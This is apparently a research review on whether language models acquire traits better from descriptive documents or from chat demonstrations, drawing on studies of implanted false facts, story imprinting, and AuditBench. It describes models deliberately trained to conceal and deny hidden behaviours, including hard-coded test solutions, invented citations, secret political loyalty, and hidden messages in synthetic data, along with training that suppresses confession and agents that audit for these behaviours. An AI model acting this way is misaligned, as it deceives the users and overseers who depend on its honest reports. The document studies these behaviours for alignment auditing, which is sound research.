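The prompted reference sets the unit of measurement, but a finetuned model can score above it. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control, reports scores for a simple prompt and for finetuning on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The two methods scored close together on agreeableness (9.72 with the prompt, 9.87 with finetuning) and almost identically on conscientiousness. On neuroticism, the prompt reached only 7.18 and finetuning reached 9.42, so the finetuned model's score would be above 1 when scaled to the prompted reference.

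Scaling has two further weaknesses. When a prompt hardly moves the raw score, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the raw scores cause large errors in the scaled score, so the probe is best left out. The prompt may also change what a model says about itself more than what it does, in which case the scaled interaction compares the trained models with a reference that has the same imbalance. Publishing the raw scores alongside the scaled ones lets readers check for both problems.

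### Varying the dose

A comparison at one dataset size can be misleading. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a few examples of a trait, had it generate new data, trained a fresh copy on that data, and repeated the process. With 24 initial examples of superstitious optimism, the trait grew stronger over the rounds in some runs, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth round. Document training was erratic too. Of 270 trials, 12 met the researchers' criterion for a growing trait, a rise of at least 15 points out of 100, set to exceed the noise between runs. These datasets were tiny, and a trait could stay roughly constant when each round used 250 or 1,000 examples. Larger experiments should therefore be less sensitive to dataset size, but this needs checking.

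Researchers can check this by training each arm at several budgets and plotting the score against the budget, usually on a logarithmic scale, to get a dose-response curve. Baines and colleagues varied their document training from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. In the larger models, more documents generally made the trained motive somewhat stronger. In the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, documents had no effect at 1, 5 or 50 million tokens. A flat curve like this is better evidence that documents don't work for a model than a failure at one budget.

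Two dose-response curves also give an exchange rate, which is the amount of description training that achieves the same score as one unit of demonstration training. If $b_{\text{desc}}(s)$ and $b_{\text{demo}}(s)$ are the budgets at which the two arms reach the scaled score $s$, the exchange rate is

$$R(s) = \frac{b_{\text{desc}}(s)}{b_{\text{demo}}(s)}.$$

Suppose it takes 2 million loss-bearing tokens of documents, or 0.4 million of chats, to reach a score of 0.5 on behaviour. The exchange rate is then 5 document tokens per chat token. The rate depends on the score. If reaching 0.7 takes 12 million tokens of documents or 0.8 million of chats, the rate there is 15. If the curve for documents levels off at 0.6, no amount of documents will reach 0.7, and the rate at that score is undefined. On self-report, the same two arms may have a rate below 1, meaning that documents could reach the same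 score with fewer tokens.

The exchange rate also depends on the unit. In the earlier example, the chats' 0.4 million loss-bearing tokens correspond to about 1.07 million tokens in total, so counting all tokens lowers the rate at 0.5 from 5 to about 1.9. Real datasets can be far more extreme. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues changed 164 of their 8,192 chat examples to favour the motive that the documents had opposed. Their paper gives the size of this change as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens in different passages, presumably because the counting methods differ. The assistant's reply is about 2% of each example, so the replies alone would come to between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens per pass. The documents contain 190 million tokens, so the ratio of document tokens to changed chat tokens is about 1,000 to 1 using the largest count and over 40,000 to 1 using the replies alone.

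### Traits are the sample

Training the same arm twice with different random seeds gives slightly different models, so careful researchers repeat their runs. De la Fuente and Conmy used three seeds for their main comparisons, while Baines and colleagues used only one for most conditions. But extra seeds make the result more precise only for the trait tested. A study of one trait still provides only one data point on whether descriptions work better than demonstrations in general.

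The standard formula for nested samples makes this concrete. With $T$ traits and $S$ seeds for each, the variance of the average format effect is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{F}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{trait}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{TS},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{trait}}$ is the spread of the true effect across traits and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread across repeated runs for one trait. Suppose these are 0.20 and 0.10. Fourteen seeds of a single trait give a standard error of 0.20 for the general claim. One seed for each of 14 traits, which takes the same number of training runs, gives 0.06.

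Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours in both formats, which is a large sample by the standards of this field. The simplest way to analyse such a set is a sign test, which counts the traits on which one format wins. If format made no difference, each trait would be like the toss of a coin. The two-sided probability of a split at least as uneven as $w$ wins out of 14, for $w$ above 7, is

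$$p = 2\sum_{k=w}^{14} \binom{14}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14}.$$

For 11 wins, $p$ is about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. For 12 wins, it is about 0.013, so a single trait can decide whether the result counts as significant. With only five traits, winning on all of them gives $p$ = 0.0625, which is still above the threshold.

A test on so few traits also misses real differences. If one format were better for three out of four traits, a study of 14 traits would have only a 28% chance of finding 12 or more wins for that format. So a 10 to 4 split is weak evidence that format doesn't matter. Because the sign test ignores the size of each win, a researcher should also report the format effect for every trait and a confidence interval for the average effect.

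All of this assumes that the traits are independent, and they may not be. Flattery, deference to users and a wish for emotional attachment could easily respond to format in the same way, and three wins on related traits are weaker evidence than three on independent ones. Training more models per trait does not enlarge the sample. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models, but these cover only 14 behaviours, each combined with two formats and two kinds of training against confession. They also chose behaviours that an auditor would find concerning, such as secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations, so 14 wins out of 14 would be strong evidence about traits of that kind but much weaker evidence about how to teach a model honesty.

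## Does the same content work better as documents or as chat?

The news item about Calder states a rule and the chat about the Danube shows a single case of it, so they differ in content as well as format. Measuring the effect of format alone requires putting the same content into both. Two groups have come close to this, one with statements about Claude's values and the other with false facts about the world.

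### Documents rewritten as answers

Kutasov and colleagues started with several sets of documents about Claude's constitution, each framing its content differently. Some documents said what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, others how Claude tends to behave in practice, and others what Claude prefers to do. The researchers then turned each set into statements of values in chat by rewording every document as the answer to a user's question. They trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

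Kutasov and colleagues compared the models on factual recall of the constitution, hallucination (making up information) and open-ended questions. In every style, documents beat chat on recall and hallucination. The difference was much less clear on the open-ended questions, although documents still looked slightly better in each style. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap narrowed because open-ended questions test behaviour more than knowledge, and chat data generally helps with behaviour. But the model answers these questions by giving its views, without being put in a situation where it has to act, so they are closer to a self-report probe than to a behavioural one.

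The chats in this experiment only describe the assistant's values, so both arms are description training in different formats. The result therefore can't settle whether a developer should train on articles about Calder's deference or on transcripts of Calder deferring. Kutasov and colleagues trained other models on chats that show good conduct or good advice, but those chats did not restate the documents' content.

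Converting the documents to chats also changes the speaker, so an unnamed writer's statement about Claude becomes the assistant's statement about itself. It may also reduce variety, which seems to matter for this kind of training, since a blog post and a podcast transcript both become answers to a user's question. When Kutasov and colleagues compared types of document, the most effective ones either imitated the many forms of pretraining text or discussed the constitution freely, much as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. They credit the open discussion and the range of formats. If they are right, some of the chats' disadvantage could come from putting everything into question-and-answer form, and chats with more varied questions and answers might do better.

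### An earlier test with false facts

Kutasov and colleagues say their result agrees with one from Slocum and colleagues, but in that earlier experiment, documents worked better than chats only when the model learned from the assistant's words alone.

Slocum and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model, to believe one false fact at a time. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their standard training set had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, plus an equal number of ordinary web texts. For the chat version, a language model listed kinds of conversation in which a reply could support the false fact, proposed specific chats of each kind, and wrote a user message and a reply for each chat. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on baking techniques and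 temperature standards. The assistant recommends 450°F as the established standard and lists supposed reasons and references.

The researchers trained one set of models on chats with loss on the assistant's words only, as is usual. These models believed the false facts less than models trained on documents did. They trained another set with loss on the user's words too, so that every word counted toward the loss, as in document training. This set did as well as the document-trained models, although the text was still laid out as a chat. For these facts, then, leaving the user's words out of the loss seems to have mattered more than the layout.

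It is not obvious why the user's words should help so much. In the baking example, the user's message has 38 words and the reply about 180, so masking removes about a sixth of the text. If that is typical, losing that much text should hardly matter, because 10,000 documents, a quarter of the full set, were enough for strong belief in the more plausible facts on direct questions. The user in the example also never mentions 450°F. Perhaps predicting both speakers leads a model to treat the transcript as a text about the world, while predicting only the replies teaches it something narrower about how the assistant talks, but Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

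They did test several other changes to the training text, which help to show what makes documents effective:

| Training text | Belief in the false fact, compared with the standard documents |
|---|---|
| Chats, with loss on the assistant's words only | Weaker |
| Chats, with loss on both speakers' words | About the same |
| Plain expository text, with the number of tokens matched | Weaker |
| 40,000 paraphrases of one background description | Similar on direct questions, much weaker on indirect ones |
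| Documents that cite well-known, invented or no institutions | About the same |
| Documents in lay language instead of technical language | Weaker on some tests |

The expository text stated the false fact directly, rather than in a news article or textbook, but it still did worse than documents with the same number of tokens. So "documents" is too broad a category for a comparison with chat. Chats could do better than paraphrases or plain exposition but worse than varied articles.

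In the comparison of paraphrases with documents, variety in the training set made little difference when the model was asked directly about the false fact. It made a large difference when the model had to use the fact to answer a question that didn't mention it, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A comparison of documents and chats that uses only direct questions could therefore miss the advantage of a more varied training set.

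These were facts about the world, and most of them contradicted something the model had already learned, whereas a constitution mostly contains new information about the assistant itself. The result for masked and unmasked chats may therefore not carry over, but this would be easy to check by also training on the users' questions in the converted chats. If that closed the gap on factual recall, the gap would have come from leaving those questions out of the loss, not from the chat layout.

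The answer matters less to a developer who follows standard practice, because the weaker chat arm is the one that resembles ordinary chat training.

### Why documents might have the advantage

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for their result is that a model learns most of what it knows about the world from documents during pretraining, so it is used to taking in information in that form. Chat data mostly teaches it how to use what it knows. When the assistant in a training chat states something new about Claude's values, the model can learn that the statement is true, but it can also learn that the assistant tends to make things up when users ask about its values. Both lessons would make the training answer more likely, but only the first adds to what the model knows.

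The chat-trained models' poor results on the hallucination test fit this account, since a model that has learned to invent answers should do badly there. However, a model that recalls less of the constitution would also guess more often. Comparing models with equal factual recall would help separate these explanations. If the chat-trained model still hallucinated more than the document-trained one, a learned habit of inventing answers would be the better explanation.

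The masking result from Slocum and colleagues also loosely fits this explanation. In their chats, the assistant contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, so "the assistant is wrong about baking" is a natural lesson for the model to draw. But the explanation doesn't by itself predict that training on the user's question would remove the problem, because the assistant's reply is just as false either way. A general preference for trustworthy sources can't explain the documents' advantage either, at least for these facts. Belief hardly changed when Slocum and colleagues replaced invented people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, or removed such references altogether.

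Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than chats. Their explanation is best treated as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly.

The starting model could also affect the comparison. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model and taught it the chat format afterwards, while Slocum and colleagues trained a finished assistant. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that, after document training, finished assistants sometimes answered normally but then continued into random tokens or pretraining-like text. This happened in about 2% to 10% of cases with gpt-oss-120b and almost never with Kimi K2.5. The researchers suspected that the model was unlearning the token that ends a reply, because documents lack chat formatting. Adding such tokens to the documents wasn't enough to fix the problem.

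They also tried a hybrid of the two layouts, in which each document followed a prompt taken from the test. This helped models recall the information during the test more than anything else they tried, which suggests that documents are weaker partly because nothing in them resembles the situation where the model needs the information. But the hybrid didn't work for every model. Some began to write in the style of the documents and became much worse chat assistants, and the researchers largely gave up the method.

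### Stories about other people

In the experiments so far, the training text made claims about the assistant or the world. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an assistant picks up traits from stories that contain no AI. The researchers generated short stories in which one human character asks another for help, and the helper has an odd trait. In one set, the helper abruptly starts talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something.

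Most of the training used an unusual chat format in which the user asked for a story and the assistant's whole reply was the story. Loss was computed only on the reply. The assistant was therefore the narrator, not the person with the trait. After training, another model talked with the assistant about everyday subjects, such as caring for a puppy, and at some point told it not to do something.

The assistant often did start talking about bees, especially when helpful characters in the stories had done so. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half about helpful characters and half about dismissive ones. One type of character talked about bees when told not to do something, and the other talked about crows. Further runs swapped the animals. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' animal in about 10%. When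 polite characters who asked for help replaced the dismissive ones, the rates were closer, at about 30% for the helpful characters' animal and 20% for the polite characters' animal.

The assistant also picked up harmful traits from stories. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper who responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user. However, in some of these cases the assistant may have been deferring to the user, withdrawing sound advice because the user seemed unhappy with it. In a stricter test, the insult had nothing to do with the advice, and the user neutrally offered a safe and an unsafe option. GPT-4.1 trained on 100 harmful stories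 almost never chose the unsafe option. With 2,000 harmful stories, it did so in 8.4% to 64.4% of responses, depending on the scenario. The evidence that stories can have this effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that 100 are enough.

A third experiment put the trait only in the narration. The helper always gave good advice, but body language suggested a liking or dislike for spreadsheets. The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between helping with a spreadsheet and giving emotional support:

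| Training stories | Probability of choosing the spreadsheet |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| No hint of a preference | 43% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% |

The preference extended to logic puzzles, which the stories did not mention. These stories are closer to description than to demonstration, since the narrator conveys the trait and the character's advice doesn't show it. But the test measured only the model's stated preference between tasks, so it is unknown whether the model would also put less effort into spreadsheets. The result for GPT-4.1 was less clear, because even the neutral stories shifted its preference substantially away from spreadsheets.

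### The same stories as plain text

The researchers also trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories as plain documents, with no user request or chat template. To test it, they put sample dialogues in the prompt that introduced either a helpful AI assistant or Fred, an irritable man who would rather be watching television.

In all five pairings of character types, the helpful assistant picked up more odd behaviour from the helpful characters than from their rivals. Fred picked up more from the dismissive and sarcastic characters. A trait can therefore pass from a story to a persona even when the training data has no chat formatting, so the main results probably don't depend on the assistant having written the stories in its own turn of a conversation.

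The experiment doesn't show which format works better, because the model and the method of bringing out the persona changed along with the format. A test of format would train copies of one base model on the two versions of the stories. Mixing in other text would also matter, since developers rarely train on synthetic stories alone. Transfer in the base model was substantially weaker when the researchers added pretraining-like text, though in their other experiments some simple traits survived mixing with ordinary chats.

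*Story Imprinting* reports a finding that is hard to explain if training selects the Assistant from the characters a model can simulate. A story about a woman who dislikes spreadsheets shifts the Assistant's preferences, even though it gives no evidence about which character the Assistant is. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans. The researchers suggest that the model learns to associate a kind of situation with a behaviour, and applies that association in similar enough situations, including its own conversations.

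If a model picks up traits more readily from characters that resemble the assistant, a comparison of documents and chats has to hold the character constant as well as the content. Suppose a character called Calder defers equally often in both formats, but is curt and unhelpful in the articles and friendly in the chats. The chats might then make the model more deferential because Calder's manner in them is closer to the assistant's own, and a researcher could easily mistake this for an effect of format.

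## What happened when fourteen behaviours were each trained both ways?

AuditBench comes close to holding the character constant. Its documents and chats portray the same invented assistant, PRISM-4 from the invented firm Nexus Research, and both derive from the same short description of an odd behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues built the collection to test tools for alignment auditing, the search for behaviours that a model hides. They wanted varied targets, so they combined each of the 14 behaviours with both formats and two kinds of training against disclosure, which produced 56 models. These all started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The researchers also trained versions of Qwen 3 14B, a smaller open model, on the same data.

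| Behaviour | What the trained model does |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Compliments the user whenever it plausibly can |
| Emotional bond | Steers conversations so that the user becomes attached to it |
| Self-promotion | Tilts summaries and comparisons in its own favour |
| Increasing pep | Becomes much more cheerful as a conversation goes on |
| Defending objects | Grows defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects |
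| Deference to users | Agrees with users who are wrong |
| Animal welfare | Withholds information from users who might harm animals |
| Hard-coded tests | Writes code that only reproduces the expected test answers, and presents it as a full solution |
| Invented citations | Makes up sources on AI safety |
| Reward flaws | Writes reward functions that a trained system could tamper with |
| Opposition to AI regulation | Casts doubt on specific AI laws |
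| Secret loyalty | Slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions |
| Contextual optimism | Gives only positive feedback to users from Anthropic |
| Data poisoning | Hides messages about AI welfare in text it believes to be synthetic data |

Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion appear in nearly every response. Other behaviours appear only when something triggers them, such as a user claiming to work at Anthropic.

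### One description, two data sets

For the document arm, Claude Opus 4.1 turned each description into a fictional account of researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4, with about ten key facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku then wrote 40,000 documents from this material, using the pipeline that Slocum and colleagues had applied to false facts. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on the documents for four of the behaviours. They reported 13 to 14 million tokens per behaviour, with a median document length of roughly 330 to 360 tokens. In one document, Nexus Research's billing department writes to a Stanford grants officer who has disputed a $12,750 bill for PRISM-4's writing services.

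The researchers wanted blunt documents, so they told Opus to make the behaviour somewhat more egregious, spell it out in every key fact and keep padding to a minimum. They also told it to mention that PRISM-4 would not admit to the behaviour.

To produce the transcripts, the researchers gave the description to a version of Claude Sonnet trained without the usual refusals and told it to play PRISM-4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 devised 3,000 scenarios and played the user in two-turn conversations. Some scenarios are borderline cases in which PRISM-4 should behave normally, so not all 3,000 transcripts demonstrate the behaviour. Another 3,000 transcripts open with ordinary messages from UltraChat, a public collection of chats, to show how PRISM-4 acts when nothing calls for the behaviour. The transcripts therefore show a good deal about where the behaviour stops. The documents probably show less, because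 the researchers discouraged any fact that didn't mention the behaviour.

Sonnet was also instructed never to acknowledge the behaviour, and to offer some other explanation if a user noticed a pattern. Both data sets therefore involve concealment by the assistant, which the documents describe and the transcripts may demonstrate.

### Did both formats install the behaviours?

A language model judged how strongly each model showed its trained behaviour in 50 scenarios per model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 models scored well above the untrained Llama. This doesn't establish that the two formats work equally well, because the researchers did not adjust the training to make both versions of a behaviour equally strong. The scenarios also resemble those in the transcripts, which favours the models trained on transcripts.

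The finished models had also been trained against disclosure, which included some demonstrations. The replication is more informative about the effect of documents alone, because Nutter and colleagues tested models straight after the document training. They used 200 user requests per behaviour and six yes-or-no questions about each response. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama's average over the four behaviours rose from 27 to 75, and Qwen 3 14B's rose from 25 to 61.

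One of the six questions was whether an ordinary assistant with the same prompt would have given a substantially different answer. The results for Llama varied by behaviour:

| Behaviour | Responses an ordinary assistant would not have given |
|---|---|
| Contextual optimism | 93.5% |
| Animal welfare | 80.5% |
| Self-promotion | 71.5% |
| Hard-coded tests | 63.5% |

Training on documents alone changed the model's behaviour in four quite different situations, including writing code. Hahm and colleagues found almost no effect from documents alone, but their test questions did not name the character, whereas the judge's instructions here refer to a prompt that does. The replication had no transcript arm, so it didn't test whether 6,000 transcripts would have done better.

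### How often the models described their own behaviour

The formats differ most clearly in self-report. Before any training against disclosure, the researchers asked each model 50 questions about hidden aims, including what it was optimising for without users' knowledge and what it would confess on the day before its decommissioning. A language model that knew the true behaviour judged each response, counting it as a confession only if the tested model talked about the behaviour rather than merely showed it. The confession rate is the share of responses counted as confessions.

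| Stage | Document-trained models | Transcript-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against disclosure | about 51% | about 9% |
| After the stronger form of that training | about 2% | about 1% |

The first row is based on 14 models and about 700 responses per format, so sampling noise can't explain the 42-point gap. The gap doesn't come from just a few behaviours either, since every document-trained model confessed frequently and most transcript-trained models did not confess reliably.

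Lucky guesses explain little of this result. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) checked how often a Llama model with no implanted behaviour would seem to confess to one. When pressed for its goals, the model gave answers that matched emotional bonding 9% of the time and self-promotion 6.5% of the time, because it tended to invent aims such as keeping users engaged. Averaged over 14 behaviours, those two rates would add about one percentage point.

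The questions did suit the documents, however. They ask about secrets without naming the behaviour, and the documents describe the behaviour as a secret flaw that outsiders discovered and PRISM-4 denies. A model trained on transcripts could know to some extent that it flatters people without considering this a hidden aim. A plainer question, such as how it usually responds when users show it their work, might have narrowed the gap.

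Prasanna and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the result. Because document-trained models readily describe their behaviour when asked and transcript-trained models rarely do, they infer that transcript-trained models lack introspective access to their behaviour. They use the term loosely to mean that a model is aware of what it does. They take the contrast from AuditBench and left the transcript-trained models out of their own experiments, so they are reinterpreting the same data rather than adding a new measurement.

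The instruction to keep the behaviour secret is another possible explanation. Claude Sonnet, which wrote the assistant's replies, had instructions to deflect suspicion, and Sonnet 4.5, which played the user, had a plan for probing further when a first reply was ambiguous. If some of those users voiced a suspicion, the transcripts would contain denials, and a model trained on them could learn to deny. There is no record of how often this happened. When the researchers wrote the opening words of a confession into the reply and let the model continue, some transcript-trained models named the behaviour, which suggests that they had been withholding something they could have stated.

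The training text in the document arm was supposed to mention that PRISM-4 denies the behaviour. The models trained on it took up the behaviour but largely failed to take up the denial, confessing in half their responses.

The term "introspective access" may also overstate what the document-trained models have. They had trained on thousands of statements about PRISM-4, and the test prompt identified them as PRISM-4, so they could have confessed by recalling those statements, without any insight into their own conduct. The 9% is more surprising because the transcript-trained models confessed even though none of their training text described their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also call it a surprising demonstration of introspection.

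### Could chats teach self-report after all?

The main experiment by Prasanna and colleagues bears on whether the chat format was the obstacle. They took the 14 document-trained models that had gone through the milder form of training against disclosure and had each one, called the teacher, answer ordinary questions from a public chat data set. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama 70B, called the student, on the teacher's answers, using the probabilities the teacher had assigned to the most likely tokens.

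| Test prompt | Teachers' confession rate | Students' highest confession rate |
|---|---|---|
| Names the assistant as PRISM-4 | about 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | about 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly | about 22% | 65% |

The comparison favours the students, because it uses the best result from each student's training run but only a single test of each teacher. The researchers report that their conclusion does not depend on this choice.

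These students had trained only on chats, few of which showed the behaviour. The clearest example is increasing pep, or cheerfulness that builds over a conversation. A single reply cannot show this, yet the student described it in over 80% of its answers to the direct prompt, against 22.5% for its teacher. The researchers also removed every training example that displayed the behaviour and trained on the text alone, and the students' confession rates did not change significantly. They attribute this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

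So a model can learn to describe a behaviour from chats, at least when a document-trained model wrote them. A shared starting point between teacher and student seems to matter, since the gains were much smaller when the student was Llama 8B, which comes from a different pretrained model. In AuditBench, Claude wrote the transcripts that Llama trained on, so any signal that depends on a shared starting point would have been lost. This could partly explain the 9%. A direct test would have Llama 70B write the transcripts with the description in its prompt. The student might still not learn to describe the behaviour, because a model that only has the description in its prompt may not pass it on the way a model trained on it does.

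### What training against disclosure changed

The second stage used conversations in which an interrogator tries to draw out the hidden behaviour. In the milder form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models trained on replies that gave nothing away. The stronger form, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), used both good and bad replies, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

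KTO removed nearly all of the difference in confession between the formats, but its exact figures need some caution because they come from models trained before a data error was fixed. In about 11% of the KTO training pairs, a user's message appeared where the assistant's reply belonged, and some models began to write the user's next message themselves. The researchers corrected the data and retrained those models. The error doesn't affect the 51% and 9% figures, which come from before the KTO stage.

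SFT appears to have hidden the document-trained models' knowledge without erasing it, since students recovered it from those models' answers to unrelated questions. The gains were smaller with KTO-trained teachers, whose own confession rates were 1% or lower. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that these teachers had lost much of their access to the behaviour.

### How easily an investigator found the behaviours

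Sheshadri's team then had a language-model agent investigate each finished model. The agent could hold ordinary conversations with the model and, in most investigations, use one additional tool. At the end, it named up to ten suspected behaviours, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them matched the true one. The team ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

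Document-trained models were much easier to investigate. With the best tool, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder second stage and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. These two groups differ in their second stage as well as their format, so the 29-point gap can't all be attributed to format. On the transcript-trained KTO models, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

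Much of the advantage depends on which tool the agent uses. One of the most effective has the target continue plain text, such as the heading of an internal memo, with no chat formatting. A document-trained model has been trained on 40,000 memos, reports and similar documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour, so it can write another. In the document-trained model with the milder second stage, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 15 of 16 with the help of text completion. The training against disclosure took place in chats, and may have done little to stop the model from writing about PRISM-4 outside them.

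Another tool makes the target write the user's next message. For contextual optimism, the target would invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. After both models had gone through the same second stage, the agent using this tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. This result covers only one behaviour, and both models had by then trained on conversations of this kind. But it shows that a transcript-trained model can be about as easy to investigate as a document-trained one when the tool suits its training.

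High audit success is therefore weak evidence that description training makes a trait more visible in ordinary use. It mainly shows that the right prompt can retrieve what a model learned from text about the trait.

### Unequal training and mixed arms

The two arms also received very different amounts of training. The replication, which kept AuditBench's training settings, made one pass through the documents in batches of eight, without packing several documents into one training example. That comes to about 5,000 weight updates, compared with 750 for one pass through 6,000 transcripts at the same batch size.

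The gap in tokens is smaller. The demonstrations that Nutter and colleagues counted in their second-stage SFT data average about 960 tokens. If the other transcripts are of similar length, the full set has nearly 6 million tokens, somewhat under half the documents' total. Only the assistant's tokens in the transcripts count toward the loss.

More training could well have strengthened self-report in the document arm. Too little training is less likely to be the only cause of the transcript arm's low self-report rate, because those models had trained enough to show the behaviour. Without models trained on larger and smaller sets of transcripts, nobody can tell whether ten times as many transcripts would have raised the 9% rate.

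The finished document-trained models were also trained on demonstrations, because the researchers mixed about 1,000 of them into the second-stage data for both arms to preserve the behaviour. Any comparison of the released models is therefore between training on documents followed by chats and training on chats in both stages.

A modest number of demonstrations after document training may matter a lot. Nutter and colleagues also tried a method they call grafting, which trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. On Llama, grafted models at first scored 32 points lower on the behaviour than models trained in the usual way. After a KTO stage with about 1,200 demonstrations per behaviour, the difference was 2 points. They suggest the demonstrations may have narrowed the gap, though they did not run the stage without them.

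Document training also had side effects that AuditBench had no arm to detect. In the replication, the untrained Llama gave made-up people, firms and products a 21% chance of being real, which rose to 71% after training on the PRISM-4 documents, even though the documents mention none of them. A model this credulous might accept more readily that it has a secret purpose. It could then confess to something more often, but its credulity would not help it name the right behaviour out of fourteen. An arm trained on documents about another invented assistant would show how much credulity contributes.

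The difference in self-report before the second stage withstands these objections best. It predates the added demonstrations, is too large to be explained by lucky guesses, and extends across many unrelated behaviours. However, the two training recipes also differed in their authors, amount of data and treatment of secrecy, and the result comes from one 70-billion-parameter model. The Qwen versions showed the behaviours but rarely reported them after both stages, which doesn't show how the two formats compared before the second. AuditBench also doesn't support ranking the formats by how strongly they instil behaviours.

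## Does a model that can state its trait also act on it?

AuditBench's transcript-trained models showed behaviours that they rarely described, so how readily a model states a trait is a poor guide to how strongly it has that trait. An assistant that calls itself honest may be describing its conduct accurately, repeating its training documents, or giving the answer that ordinary text about AI assistants makes likely.

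### Ways of asking

Researchers use several kinds of self-report probe, and each can pick up something besides the model's own trait:

| Kind of question | Example | What else could produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open question about values | "What are three important values?" | Values that most assistants profess |
| Choice between fixed answers | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | A general leaning towards one of the words |
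| Prediction of its own behaviour | How often would you drop a correct answer if a user objected? | A general idea of how assistants behave |
| Question about a named character | What does Claude think about this? | Recall of text about the character |

An open-ended question doesn't suggest an answer, so a model that names the trait must have some tendency to bring it up. But assistants already claim most of the traits that developers want, such as honesty, so the answers are weak evidence that persona training had an effect unless they are compared with answers from a model without that training.

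Fixed answer choices are easier to score, but they include the right word. A model that would never mention risk when describing itself can still pick "risk" over "safety", and would do so half the time by guessing.

Researchers can check a model's predictions about its own behavior. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark of such predictions, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's final answer. Current models had some skill but made systematic mistakes on simple questions.

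Claude should give the same answer whether a researcher asks what "you" think or what Claude thinks. If the question is about AI assistants in general, its answer should differ, at least where its own behaviour is unusual.

### What Gemini 3 Flash could say and what it did

The Google DeepMind team measured both stated knowledge and behaviour. It made two kinds of training data from a traits document, which briefly listed the positive traits it wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have. For midtraining, it generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers set in a world where Gemini has these traits. For chat training, it used context distillation, with Gemini 3.1 Pro instructed to show the relevant trait when answering users' questions, without exaggerating it or mentioning the document.

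The two pipelines were similar. The team split the traits document into pieces and had Gemini 3.1 Pro invent scenarios in which each trait would matter. For the chats, it turned each scenario into a user's question and checked that the question was realistic and would bring out the trait. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted an answer, then revised it in a separate conversation to fit the trait better. A final stage removed poor answers and near-duplicate questions.

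To test knowledge, the team asked open questions such as "List five important principles for how LLMs should interact with humans". Another model scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a trait in the document, and the team averaged the scores. The team kept the questions abstract to measure recall alone.

The four behavioural tests put the model in situations unlike the training chats, in which a user asked for difficult advice and the assistant replied once:

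| Test | Situation | Main difference from the training chats |
|---|---|---|
| AI delusion validation | The model plays a therapist, and a second model plays a client who tries to get it to confirm delusions | A long conversation in which the delusions escalate |
| ODCV | The model can reach a performance target by violating a constraint | Tool use and pressure to perform |
| Agentic misalignment | The model handles emails, faces a threat to its goal or autonomy, and can respond by leaking information, for example | Tool use and a conflict that involves the model itself |
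| Audit agents | A second model has five turns to provoke a violation of one trait | An opponent that changes its strategy as it goes |

Chat training improved results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Midtraining improved results on most of them, and its gains often added to those from chat training. Chat training generally helped more, but on the knowledge test midtraining was far more effective than chat training alone. The team's first midtrained models recalled the traits better than before but did not reliably show them in conversation.

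Document training had a clear advantage over chat training on self-report but no consistent advantage on behaviour, which is the pattern to expect if descriptions mainly teach a model to talk about a trait. However, the knowledge test favoured document training. The team had told Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep the traits document out of its answers, so the chats omitted the statements used to score the test. The questions were also about values and LLMs in general, not about what Gemini itself does. A midtrained model could score well by learning that these are good principles for an LLM, without treating them as its own.

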